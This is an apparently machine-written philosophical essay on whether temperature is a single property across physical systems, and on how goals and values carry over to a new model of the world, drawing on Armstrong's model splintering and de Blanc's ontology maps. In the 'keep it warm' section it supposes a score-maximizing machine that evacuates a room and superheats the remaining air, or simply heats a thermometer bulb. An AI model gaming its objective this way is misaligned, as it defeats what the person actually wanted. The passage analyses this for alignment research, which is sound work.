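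He argues that this creates a problem for the general property, using the example of jade. Jade is two minerals with different compositions, jadeite and nephrite, though people once thought it was one. Suppose that millions of jade samples have all been green, and we then discover that every one of them was jadeite. We have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is, so we don't have good evidence that jade is green.

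If we let the jadeite samples count for all jade, we could confirm almost anything. Green emeralds would be evidence that everything that is an emerald or a ruby is green, which implies that rubies are green. Emeralds can also be described with an "or", as African emeralds or emeralds from elsewhere, but this makes no difference because they are alike in the ways that matter. A law has to be *projectible*, meaning that examined cases give a reason to expect the same of the next one. Kim holds that a category made of unlike things can't appear in laws.

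Kim then applies this to pain. Suppose experiments on humans show that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If this effect depends on how human brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired differently, the experiments give no reason to expect the same of Martians. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, say that being in pain is having some physical property that plays the right role. Kim replies that having one of several properties is just having the first or the second or the third, and Fodor refused to count that sort of list as a kind.

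Kim therefore concludes that there can be separate sciences of human pain and reptile pain, but no single science of pain. He accepts that pain "as a kind does not survive". He suggests that we can either accept the list as a property after all or treat "pain" as a useful concept that doesn't match any single property in the world. "Table" is a concept of this kind, since tables exist but there are no laws of nature about tables as such. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's conclusion and defends the usual view that multiply realized kinds can be proper scientific kinds.

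If temperature divided into separate properties, as Kim says pain does, there would be a gas temperature, a solid temperature, a radiation temperature and so on. One problem is that "solid" is too broad a category. Atoms in diamond and in lead have different average kinetic energies at the same temperature, so a local reduction to kinetic energy would need a separate formula for every degree of stiffness.

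The central laws about temperature apply across different structures, which is the more serious problem for the view that there are only local temperatures. When a thermometer hangs in a sunny room, mercury exchanges energy with glass, glass with air, and all three with radiation. The zeroth law covers all these exchanges. Someone who held that view would have to replace it with a separate law for each pair of structures. Twenty structures would need 190 laws, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all fitted together. Pain has no counterpart to this, because contact between a human and an octopus doesn't bring their pain to a common value.

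### What ∂E/∂S describes

The obvious explanation for why the 190 laws fit together is that all the structures have something in common. Norsen regards the statistical definition, T = ∂E/∂S, as a single microphysical definition that covers them all, rather than a list of mechanisms joined by "or". Someone who knew the definition but had never heard of radiation could apply it to radiation without adding anything to it.

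Temperature also does well on Kim's test of projectibility. If physicists had tested the rule that heat flows from 400 K to 300 K using only gases, they would still have been right to expect it to hold for radiation. Prevost in effect did expect this, long before anyone could count the states of radiation. Physicists had confirmed just as thoroughly that gas molecules have an average kinetic energy of (3/2)kT, but that rule fails for electrons in copper. So "temperature" is projectible in laws about energy exchange, but behaves like "jade" in claims about how particular materials hold energy.

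A critic might say that this only moves the problem, since ∂E/∂S doesn't describe anything the gas and the radiation are both doing. It may be just a functional role, written in mathematics, that is realized in many different ways.

This has some merit. The definition does leave out what a system consists of, as a functional definition does, and the formula alone isn't enough to make something a temperature. In an imaginary market, 1,000 traders hand 10,000 identical coins to one another at random until every division of the coins is equally likely. The arithmetic is the same as for units of energy among oscillators. One more coin multiplies the number of possible divisions by about 1.1, so the market has a "temperature" of 1/ln 1.1, or about 10.5 coins. If a second market has twice as many coins per trader, its temperature is about 20.5 coins, and when the two merge, coins will flow from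 the second to the first. This is a valid use of the mathematics, but the market can't be called hotter or colder than a cup of tea, because coins can't flow into the tea as energy can.

So the gas and the radiation share more than a pattern. The energy each holds and the number of states open to it are physical facts about it, and the formula combines them into a quantity that every such system has. Having this quantity is different from having some property or other that plays a certain role, which was the description Kim turned into a list.

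On this view, whether temperature is deeply variable in Endicott's sense depends on what counts as a physical property. If only the motions of particles count, air and radiation have nothing in common and the variability is deep. If energy and the number of available states also count, air and radiation have ∂E/∂S in common and the variability is minimal. A physicist seems to have little reason to exclude energy and the number of states.

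According to *The limits of physicalism* (1999), one of the main aims of Mark Wilson's 1985 paper *What Is This Thing Called "Pain"?* was to show what is wrong with arguing that psychological properties can't be physical because they are functional. The paper examines the assumptions about science behind such arguments. Temperature supports Wilson's case, since its definition is as independent of materials as any definition of a mental state, and nobody doubts that temperature is physical. But this removes only one obstacle to treating pain the same way, because there is still nothing known that plays the role for pain that energy plays for temperature.

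Temperature also complicates Lawrence Shapiro's objection to multiple realization. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one aren't different realizations of a corkscrew, because the metals are equally good for pulling corks. If two realizers do differ in ways that matter, he expects the laws that cover both to be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. But air and radiation share laws that aren't dull, including the limit on the efficiency of engines and the Boltzmann distribution. Shapiro could fairly answer that air and radiation must then be alike in the way that matters, so temperature isn't multiply realized, which is close to saying that it is one property.

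### Boiling liquids and magnets

Robert Batterman asks instead how things with different parts can behave alike. His answer, published in 2000, uses what physicists call universality. NECSI, the New England Complex Systems Institute, gives the standard example of a liquid turning to gas at its critical point (the temperature and pressure at which the difference between the two disappears) and a magnet losing its magnetism as it heats up. Near the critical point, the difference in density between liquid and gas shrinks roughly as the cube root of the difference between the current temperature and the critical temperature. The magnetization of some magnets shrinks with the same power, to within the accuracy of the measurements.

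Physicists explain this with a method called the renormalization group. They replace each small block of the material with a single average unit, rescale the result so that it looks like the original, and repeat. Most details of the forces between molecules or atoms matter less at each step, until they no longer affect the large-scale behaviour. A few features continue to matter, such as the number of dimensions the material extends in and the number of directions its magnetization can point in. Materials that share those features end up with the same description, even if they differ in other ways.

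Batterman sees this as the general pattern behind multiple realization. The explanation shows that most of the details make no difference, and he thinks this makes it hard to see the higher-level behaviour as reducing to the lower. Alexander Franklin agrees that universality is a paradigm of multiple realization in physics and that the renormalization group explains it best, but argues that the explanation itself reduces to facts about the parts. The steps above seem to support Franklin's position better, because each step starts from a description of the parts and their forces, and these determine which details stop mattering.

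Temperature has a simpler explanation of the same type. The argument about two bodies sharing energy shows that equilibrium depends only on how each body's number of states changes with its energy. The likeness also holds across more materials than in universality, which sorts materials into classes. A magnet whose atoms can point only up or down behaves like a boiling liquid, while one whose atoms can point in any direction loses its magnetism according to a slightly different power. Thermal equilibrium has no such classes, and both magnets can be at the same temperature as the liquid.

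### Whether the word kept its meaning

The current definition of temperature may cover every case, but people started with a different one. In the 1960s Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend challenged the idea that science simply accumulates knowledge. Kuhn argued that in a scientific revolution a new framework replaces all or part of an older, incompatible one. If a concept gets its meaning from the theory around it, the meaning changes when the theory does, even if people keep using the same word.

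Feyerabend applied this to temperature. He allowed that scientists could redefine "temperature" as mean kinetic energy, but said the word would then mean something different from what it meant in the classical science of heat. Besides the argument about the second law, this is his main reason for seeing a break, and it holds only if a concept's meaning is its definition.

Norsen divides the history into three stages, with a definition for each. Temperature was first the property that thermometers measure, then the mean kinetic energy of molecules, and then dE/dS. He argues that the concept survived both changes for these reasons:

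- At each change, scientists kept what they already believed about temperature. Nobody who accepted the kinetic theory stopped believing that thermometers measure temperature.
- Each new definition explained the one before. Molecular collisions explain why a thermometer ends up at the temperature of its surroundings, and counting states explains why mean kinetic energy gives the right answer for a gas.
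- People agreed about temperatures while they disagreed about heat. In 1780 Lavoisier and Laplace declined to choose between heat as a fluid and heat as motion, and suggested that both might be true at once.

Norsen compares a definition to an executive summary, which picks out what is most important given what people know at the time. On this view, which he takes partly from Ayn Rand, a better definition is a sign that people have learned more about the same thing.

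The history of the word "caloric" supports him. A chemical dictionary of 1820 defined caloric as the agent behind heat and combustion, and suggested only as a hypothesis that it was a fluid. That definition could have survived the discovery that heat is a form of energy. But people came to associate the word so closely with the fluid that, as Maxwell later explained, nobody could use it neutrally any more. It went out of use along with the fluid theory. "Temperature" lasted because people tied it to thermometers and the flow of heat rather than to a hypothesis about what lay behind them.

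Norsen's first reason needs some correction, though. He says that physicists who accept the statistical definition still believe that the temperature of any material system is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. This proportionality fails for diamond at room temperature, so moving from the kinetic definition to the statistical one also meant giving up that general claim. Physicists kept the older, less specific beliefs about which things are hotter and when heat stops flowing.

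Norsen also rejects Putnam's theory of meaning, the best-known alternative to Feyerabend's. On Putnam's account, people fix the meaning of "water" by pointing at some water and saying that the word applies to whatever has the same underlying nature. Chemists later discovered that this nature is H₂O. Norsen objects that nobody can point at a temperature in this way, and that temperature has two equally good candidates for its underlying nature, mean kinetic energy and dE/dS. The first objection is strong. A person who points at a hot stove also points at its colour, its weight and how hot it feels. People needed thermometers and some knowledge of heat to pick out temperature from the rest. The second objection is weaker, because the two candidates are not equally good beyond gases.

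Norsen claims that physicists who speak of the temperature of the cosmic background, or of negative temperatures, mean exactly what people meant in the seventeenth century. This is plausible for the cosmic background, which can be in equilibrium with molecules. It is also plausible for the negative temperatures of inverted spins on the Boltzmann definition, because heat flows from them into anything at a positive temperature. The claim doesn't hold for bodies moving close to the speed of light, because nothing in the seventeenth-century use of the word favours one of the relativistic rules over the others. It is therefore doubtful that the word already had a definite meaning there for later physicists to discover.

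### Why jade split and temperature didn't

In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that some of the stone called jade differed in composition from the rest. The two minerals are jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron. Both are hard to break and can be green, so carvers used them for the same things, and a single word for both is still useful.

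Before anyone analysed them, jade and temperature would have looked like similar categories. People recognized each by a few outward signs, which turned out to have different microscopic causes in different instances. Three differences between them explain why chemists divided jade into two minerals while physicists kept a single concept of temperature.

One difference between temperature and jade is that things with a temperature affect each other because of it. A hot gas warms cold copper, and the difference in temperature determines which way the energy flows. Being jade doesn't make a piece of jadeite and a piece of nephrite affect each other.

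A better theory also supplied a common definition for temperature but not for jade. Chemistry explains the toughness of both jadeite and nephrite by how the crystals of each interlock, but it does not classify jade as a mineral. Anyone who wants to define jade has to name the two minerals or go back to its outward signs.

Finally, knowledge about temperature carries over to new cases. Somebody who has measured the temperature of an oven's walls can predict the whole spectrum of the radiation inside. By contrast, a chemist who has studied only jadeite can't predict the density of nephrite, which is about a tenth lower.

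Temperature divides in some cases, but not in the way jade did. Every sample of jade turned out to be one of two minerals, and a test can show which. When temperature divides, the same thing has several values at once. Sunlight, for example, has a far higher temperature by its colour than by its energy density, and no further test would show that one of these is its real temperature.

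## Carrying a valued category into a new model of the world

Physicists can accept several temperatures for one beam of sunlight, because each is useful for predicting something. Someone who cares about a category needs more than good predictions, because when a new model of the world replaces the old one, they have to decide what in the new model to go on caring about.

### People who value warmth

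*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, approaches this decision through a parable about a people who value warmth for its own sake. They like to feel warm, but they also want the world around them to be warm, just as most of us want our friends to be happy and wouldn't settle for falsely believing that they are.

Their scientists suggest that heat is the kinetic energy of particles moving at random. The people reject the idea because imagining the particles, however fast they move, gives them no feeling of warmth, but the scientists then prove the idea correct.

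One possible reaction is despair. There is no such thing as heat, only particles that have no temperature, and hot water merely tricks the nerves in a hand. The other is to conclude that heat is real and has turned out to have parts. The water is as warm as ever, its warmth consists of moving particles, and people who value warmth should value that. The article calls this second reaction rescuing the utility function, and argues for it roughly as follows:

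1. People's feelings attach to the picture of the world they are born with, in which warmth is a basic quality. It is no surprise that a picture of tiny billiard balls doesn't set those feelings off.
2. Whether heat consists of moving particles is a question of fact. Whether to care about moving particles is a question of value. Someone who says in despair that heat doesn't exist has added a value judgement, namely that only a basic quality can be worth anything.
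3. Nobody has any reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the picture people are born with. Anyone who makes that a condition for caring will probably end up caring about nothing.
4. So by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X.

The words "by default" leave room for other considerations. One check on the result is that someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before the discovery should still prefer it afterwards. Another is to ask what these people would have thought if they had always known what heat is and nobody had suggested that it was a reason for despair.

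Arbital admits that consistency alone doesn't force anyone to accept this. A confused agent has learned the new physics but hasn't reconciled it with its old feelings about warmth. It could become an indifferent agent, which has erased all those feelings and doesn't want them back, or an agent that values naturalistic heat, which has transferred them to disordered kinetic energy. Both outcomes are free of internal conflict, and an agent that has reached one has no reason to move to the other. A wish for coherence therefore gives the confused agent no reason to prefer either. The article appeals instead to the feelings the confused agent still has, and suggests that indifference looks worse by those feelings.

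This argument is modest. It would have no effect on a machine that was already indifferent, but it suits human beings, who are confused agents in this sense and remain open to persuasion because they can't rewrite their own feelings.

It also gives no method for finding Y. The parable supplies Y, and its physics is out of date, because the kinetic rule fails for diamond and the electrons in copper. If these people had transferred their feelings to kinetic energy, they would have had to transfer them again when physicists adopted ∂E/∂S.

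The article's hard case is a people who had counted the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as the same valuable warmth. This is an easy mistake because the chemical that makes chilis hot activates a nerve receptor that also responds to temperatures above about 43 °C. Under the default rule, when these people learn that the two are different, they have two kinds of valuable warmth, one in fires and one in peppers. But they might instead decide that they had cared about the peppers only because they thought the peppers had the same warmth as fire. Arbital allows for either outcome and gives no general rule for which lower-level things should inherit the value.

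Another complication is that people may have built a theory on top of the feeling. Suppose they believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and decided that this fluid made warmth good. Once the fluid theory fails, they could value whatever is closest to caloric, perhaps electricity. Arbital favors going back to the original feeling about warmth and starting again, because the theory rested on a factual mistake. The same applies to someone who defines goodness as what God wants and then stops believing in God.

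The right response is less clear when a moral theory doesn't rest on a mistake. In the article's example, Alice believes in private property and then realizes that everything she owns consists of atoms, including her body, which exchanges some of them with the air at every breath. She could apply her theory to atoms and not worry much about the breathing, or she could go back to her feelings about ownership and reward and work out a new theory. But going back that far could lose much of what people now value most, such as the conviction that everyone has rights, because it is explicit theory that no baby is born with. Some of it has a history that includes beliefs many people no longer hold. For instance, Christian theology seems to have contributed to opposition to slavery.

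### A map between two models

Unlike a person, who can see that the water is still warm, a machine needs a procedure to work this out. De Blanc uses models with a short list of hidden states. For each action, the model gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and for each state, the probability of each observation the agent might make.

To translate a goal, he looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map is stochastic, meaning it can send a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The old utility function U scores each old state, and a new state's score is the average of those scores, weighted by the probabilities in φ. This new utility function is written U∘φ.

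He chooses φ together with a second map, from the old model to the new one, so that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, suppose we translate the current state from the new model into the old, take a step to the left there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the models swapped, and for predictions of what the agent will observe. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and has a program adjust both maps to make the total as small as it can.

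His test case is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
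| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end keeps its score of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. The new middle cell has no counterpart in the old corridor, so the map divides it almost equally between the two old middle cells. Both corridors are symmetrical, so the models give no reason to favour one of those cells over the other.

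The split makes no difference for this goal. But if the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell, the new second cell would score 1 and the middle cell 0.503. Whether these scores are sensible depends on why the agent wanted to be there. If the agent likes being near a stove at one end, it is about right for the middle cell to score between its neighbours. If the old second cell mattered because it had a door, the middle cell either has the door or doesn't, and 0.503 is wrong in both cases.

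The method can't distinguish these situations because it chooses φ without using the utility function. Two agents with the same models and opposite goals would get the same φ. This prevents an agent from choosing a translation that makes its goal easy, but it also means φ preserves the distinctions that matter for prediction, whether or not the agent cares about them. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and presents it as a starting point, not a solution.

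*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a stricter definition for cases where each model describes a situation by a list of numbers, one per feature. It defines a "linear ontology translation" as a linear rule that turns the new list into the old one for every situation. For example, if the new list contains the masses of jadeite and nephrite, adding them gives the old "mass of jade". Someone who valued jade at a fixed amount per kilogram would then value both minerals at that amount. This is the default treatment of peppers and fires in mathematical form, and it also leaves out the possibility that the discovery changes what people want.

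### Goals with more than one successor

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, focuses on goals that have no single best translation. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that a concept sometimes has one clear extension, sometimes several and sometimes a mixture. He puts visiting an unfamiliar place and learning new laws of physics on one continuum. In both cases, the old examples may not determine what to do next. Some people would still separate the two, because a program that has seen only black cats and white dogs can misclassify a white cat without any change to its model.

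Armstrong describes a model as

M = {F, E, Q}.

In a model M = {F, E, Q}, F is a set of features, such as pressure or temperature. E is the set of environments, or combinations of features, in which the model works. Q gives the probability of some features given others. A second model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} is a refinement of M if it covers at least the same environments and predicts at least as well. Comparing the two models requires a map q from some of the new environments to the old ones, and at least one new environment must map to each old one.

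His example is the ideal gas law. The features of M are the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, Q is the law itself, and E contains conditions close to those in an ordinary room. The refinement M* adds the volume that the molecules themselves take up, which differs from gas to gas. This makes it possible to use the more accurate van der Waals equation, which also allows for the attraction between molecules:

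(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT

where a measures the attraction and b the volume taken up per molecule. The map q simply forgets the new information. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen under the same conditions are different environments in M* and the same environment in M.

The refinement hardly matters near atmospheric pressure, but it matters more at higher pressures. For a mole of gas (6 × 10²³ molecules) in a one-litre tank at 0 °C, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 22.4 atmospheres, whatever the gas. The van der Waals equation predicts about 22.9 atmospheres for helium and 19.8 for carbon dioxide.

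Now suppose that an agent has a reward function R, a rule that scores environments in the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* in the new model that gives the same scores wherever the two models overlap:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)).

A goal may have many successors in a new model. Someone who has only handled gases near atmospheric pressure could aim to keep a tank full and measure fullness by either the amount of gas or the pressure. For carbon dioxide under those conditions, the two measures agree to within about half a per cent. They disagree in the one-litre tank, which at 22.4 atmospheres holds about 1.15 moles of carbon dioxide instead of the one mole the ideal gas law predicts. The goal of a full tank now has two conflicting successors, and Armstrong says that in such cases the refinement splinters the reward function.

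He counts only natural refactorings, those that are simple to state in terms of the new features. Otherwise every goal would splinter, since "keep the tank full, except next Tuesday" also agrees with everything up to now. But the definition doesn't specify how simple a refactoring must be or how much disagreement to tolerate, and both are matters of degree.

The order in which an agent learns things can also hide a splintering. A machine might learn to collect red cubes from a pile that otherwise contains only blue eggs, so its goal could be red things or cubes. If it then moves to a pile with cubes and eggs of both colours while it can detect only colour, it will go on collecting red things. When it later learns to detect shape, "collect red things" will still have an obvious meaning, so the machine won't notice that its goal could have been cubes. For this reason Armstrong wants an agent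 to compare each new model with the situation in which it first learned its goal, not just with its previous model.

When a goal does splinter, Armstrong suggests that a machine should ask people what they want, and act more cautiously the further the resulting concepts diverge. Asking works if people know the answer and the machine doesn't, but sometimes people don't know either. He imagines a machine in ancient Greece that Homer has told to increase people's honour. The people around Homer would have felt sure that honour was one thing, but it has since divided into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance and several other concepts. Armstrong expects modern concepts such as happiness to splinter too, so advising Homer to use them would not solve the problem.

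### Variables that carry over

Variables that meet Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions, mediation and redundancy, can't splinter in this way, at least within the range of observations on which two models agree.

If a model fully explains the correlations between two separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium, its hidden variables must carry everything the chunks have in common. That includes the temperature, because each chunk alone is enough to determine it, so the hidden variables must determine it too. The converse holds because another agent could choose a complete description of the first chunk as its hidden variable, which also accounts for all the correlations. If the temperature has to be recoverable from every hidden variable that explains the correlations, it has to be recoverable from the first chunk alone and, by the same argument, from the second alone, which is the redundancy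 condition.

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell calculate how much a small failure matters. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is very close to fair. The theorem shows that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

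They also show that a system's states at two different times can share such a variable if some part of the state stays fixed while everything else gets thoroughly mixed. The spins in lithium fluoride seem to fit this description for a few seconds, because they exchange energy much faster with each other than with the lattice. An early snapshot and a later one would have the same spin temperature but almost nothing else in common.

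Many categories have no variable of this kind. The heights of two sisters are correlated, but neither height is enough to determine what the sisters share.

Even when there is a guarantee, it is only that each model's variable is a function of the other's. It doesn't determine which numerical scale to use. Kelvin's T, Skow's −1/T and the reading of a mercury thermometer all carry the same information about an ordinary gas, so they count as the same variable under the theorem. An agent that wants the room at exactly 20 °C can use any of them, but an agent whose utility rises in proportion to the temperature has to know which scale to use.

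### "Keep it warm"

The physics of temperature makes it possible to follow a splintering in detail. The example below is not Armstrong's, though it uses his terms. Someone in a living room tells a machine to keep it warm. The original model covers ordinary rooms, and "warm" is one of its features. The machine then learns physics and finds three natural refactorings:

- the mean kinetic energy of the particles, converted to kelvins with the (3/2)kT formula
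- the statistical temperature, ∂E/∂S
- the reading of an ordinary thermometer.

They agree about the air in the room and disagree almost everywhere else:

| | Mean kinetic energy | ∂E/∂S | Ordinary thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air in a room at 20 °C | 293 K | 293 K | 293 K |
| Crystal at 300 K with inverted spins | the same as before the inversion | −300 K for the spins, 300 K for the lattice | 300 K |
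| Solar corona, near the Parker Solar Probe's closest approach | about a million K | about a million K | about 1,300 K in sunlight |

Inverting the spins in a crystal of lithium fluoride doesn't change how fast its atoms move, so neither their kinetic energy nor the thermometer reading changes. But if temperature is defined as ∂E/∂S, the spins are now hotter than any star. If the machine scores warmth by T, it will rate −300 K as far too cold, and if it scores warmth by −1/T, it will rate −300 K as hotter than any ordinary fire. The Gibbs temperature would give another answer. But when a gram of this crystal in a field of one tesla gives up the spins' extra energy, its atoms warm by about two billionths of a degree, which is too little for anyone holding it to feel.

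The corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere, is around a million degrees but contains few particles to transfer heat, according to The Planetary Society. NASA uses the distinction between temperature and heat to explain why its Parker Solar Probe can fly through the corona without melting. In *How Hot Is the Sun's Corona?*, Nicola Fox, the mission's project scientist, compares the corona to an oven, where a hand in the hot air doesn't burn unless it touches a surface.

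The random motion of the molecules in a cubic metre of room air has a total energy of about 150,000 joules. Where the probe comes closest to the Sun, a cubic metre of the corona contains very roughly 10 billion electrons and as many ions, and their total kinetic energy is less than a millionth of a joule. A thermometer there would mostly respond to sunlight, which Astronomy's *How NASA protects its solar probe from the Sun* puts at up to 500 times its strength at the Earth. Sunlight that strong would heat a small black ball to about 1,300 K and quickly kill an unprotected person. But a thermometer in the shade, heated only by the million-degree gas, would cool to far below freezing, because it would radiate energy faster than the gas could supply it.

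This matters for a machine that tries to make its score as high as possible. If it measures temperature by mean kinetic energy or ∂E/∂S, it could pump nearly all the air out of the living room and heat the rest to a million degrees. Heating so little air would take almost no energy. If it uses the thermometer, it could just warm the bulb.

The speaker probably wanted their body to lose heat at a comfortable rate, which none of the three refactorings quite captures. This rate of heat loss is a fourth refactoring, and it depends on the temperature and density of the air, any draught, the radiation from the walls and the speaker's clothing. It agrees closely enough with the other three in ordinary rooms, and it gives sensible results for the crystal and the corona. But it comes from asking why the speaker wanted warmth, and more research on the corona wouldn't have produced it.

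The people in the parable can't use this answer, because they value warmth in the world and not for comfort. They would have to decide whether the corona is very warm, as the average energy of its particles suggests, or hardly warm, as their total energy suggests. If they had redefined warmth as mean kinetic energy before anyone measured the corona, they would see nothing to decide, like the machine that learned about colour before shape. They would have to think again about fires and summers to notice that they had a choice.

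### Predicting and valuing

One objection to using temperature as a guide for extending valued categories is that physicists never had to ask which successor concept captured what people wanted when they lit a fire. They chose ∂E/∂S over mean kinetic energy because it predicts which way energy will flow between any two bodies. When they argued about inverted spins, they again asked which definition kept which laws. If a category survives because it helps people predict, that is good evidence that it corresponds to something real, but not that this real thing is what made the old cases worth caring about.

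Philosophers have had a related argument about concepts in general. Rudolf Carnap recommended explication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* defines as replacing an unclear, inexact concept with a clearer, more exact one. One of his examples was replacing "warmer" with "higher in temperature". He wanted the new concept to be precise, simple and fruitful, meaning that it should appear in many laws. It had to be similar to the old concept only in most cases. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and Carnap would go by the thermometer rather than by touch.

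P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication, Carnap's method of replacing an ordinary concept with a more exact one, doesn't solve philosophical problems about the ordinary concept when the replacement is a scientific one. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. People usually summarize his objection as saying that explication changes the subject. *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2017) argues that this summary is unfair to Strawson and that the replies so far don't defeat his full argument. Other philosophers defend Carnap.

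However strong the complaint is against Carnap, it is more serious for values than for physics. Changing the subject to something more predictable is usually progress in physics, but when people do this with something they care about, they may lose what they cared about.

The best reply is that prediction doesn't settle what is valuable, but the two are still related. People learned to use "warm" because warm things have reliable effects, such as melting ice, drying clothes and stopping a person from shivering. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which they take to show that babies have mostly picked out the category before they hear the word. If people identified most valued categories by such effects, a new model that predicts the same effects should still contain what they valued, at least in familiar cases. This makes the default in the parable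 reasonable.

People also need a better model to say what they wanted. The case against counting the corona as warm depends on the difference between how energetic its particles are and how much energy they can deliver. Someone who had only the old word "warm" could not have made that case or stated the fourth refactoring. Physics provides the candidate refactorings, even if people have to choose among them on other grounds.

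This reply seems sufficient where the candidates agree. When they disagree, one of the few tools available is Arbital's question of what people would have thought if they had always known. It works quite well for the corona. People who had grown up near such a gas would probably have had one word for how fast its particles move and another for how well it warms a hand, and only the second would have been related to comfort. The question is harder to use for honour. People today have grown up knowing that reputation, integrity, chastity and vengeance are different things, and they value some of these much more than others. But they also have different values from the people of Homer's time, so their preferences don't show which part Homer's contemporaries would have kept.

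## Extending welfare to animals and artificial systems

A person's welfare, or well-being, is how well their life is going for them. Anyone who asks about the welfare of an octopus or a computer program also has to ask what welfare consists of. Philosophers have three main accounts:

- *Hedonism* identifies welfare with pleasure and the absence of pain, so only something that can feel has any.
- *Desire satisfaction* theories identify it with getting what one wants. They might apply to a machine that has goals but no feelings, depending on what counts as wanting.
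- *Objective list* theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for whoever has them, even if that person neither wants nor enjoys them.

The accounts usually give the same answer for people, who mostly want and enjoy the things on objective lists. Welfare splinters, in Armstrong's terms, when the accounts are applied to a chess program that wins every game, because they give different answers. Under hedonism, the program gains nothing unless it can feel. On a desire theory, it gains something if pursuing checkmate counts as wanting it. On some objective lists, winning might be an achievement that is good for the program.

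Many people who measure animal welfare adopt hedonism. The Welfare Footprint project, for example, counts only experiences that feel good or bad when it estimates how much animals suffer. On this view, being unable to perform a natural behaviour affects a caged animal's welfare only if the animal misses it. A test for consciousness is therefore most relevant under hedonism, and a test of preferences under desire theories.

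### Utility and heat

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern compared utility, a number for how much a person prefers something, with heat. Most economists then held that people can rank what they want, but that it makes no sense to ask how much more they want one thing than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that the theory of heat had started in the same position, when people could feel that one body was warmer than another but had no meaningful way to say by how much.

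Nobody at that stage could have predicted that physicists would need separate numbers for the quantity of heat and the temperature, or how they would find them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred that it is rash to declare any concept permanently unmeasurable. That is a reason to keep an open mind about utility, but it doesn't show that utility can be measured, so they also proposed a method for measuring it.

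Their example is someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Offer this person, say Ann, a choice between a certain cup of coffee and a gamble that gives tea with probability p and milk otherwise. Then adjust p until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.6, and we give tea the value 1 and milk the value 0, coffee has the value 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, every option has a number U such that

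U(gamble) = p U(tea) + (1 − p) U(milk)

and the person always prefers the option with the higher number. The method leaves the zero and the unit open, since aU + b describes the same choices for any positive a and any b. Utility on this method is therefore like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, as von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out.

Because the unit is open, the method can't compare two people. Suppose Bob prefers milk to coffee and coffee to tea, and he and Ann have to share one pot:

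| | Ann | Bob | Total | Total if Bob's numbers are multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Milk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Coffee gives the highest total in one case and milk in the other. Both versions of Bob's numbers predict the same choices, so nothing he or Ann does can show which total is right.

The numbers also describe preferences, which may not match welfare. Ann's 0.6 could mean that her enjoyment of coffee is a little more than halfway between her enjoyment of milk and of tea, but it could equally mean that it is exactly halfway and she dislikes gambling. Skow's rival temperature scale raised the same difficulty, because it kept the order of Kelvin's scale but changed the spacing.

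### Whether happiness scales have equal steps

Most research on human welfare relies on surveys that ask, for example, how satisfied people are with their lives from 0 to 10. Researchers then average the answers, which seems to assume that each step on the scale represents the same change in satisfaction. Psychologists disagree about whether mental attributes are quantities at all, and *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* notes that this affects which statistical methods they can justifiably use. People could at first only rank temperatures as hotter or colder, but later learned to measure them as quantities, so the fact that people can only rank their feelings now doesn't prove that they will never be able to measure them.

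Pessimists can reply that the feelings themselves might have only an order. There would then be no fact about whether the step from misery to indifference is larger than the step from indifference to joy, and better surveys could not answer this objection. Larroulet Philippi, in *On the Quantity Objection*, regards this as the only argument that could settle the debate in the pessimists' favour. The same doubt applied to temperature until statistical mechanics provided strong evidence that it has real intervals, but nobody has a comparable theory of happiness.

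In *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, Wodak (2018) defends the more modest conclusion that we aren't justified in believing that the steps on welfare scales are equal. He contrasts the Celsius scale, whose steps are equal, with the Richter scale for earthquakes. The difference in energy between magnitudes 6 and 7 is a million times that between 2 and 3. A welfare scale might be like the Richter scale, because the range from slight discomfort to agony is enormous and people tend to compress large ranges when they report brightness or loudness.

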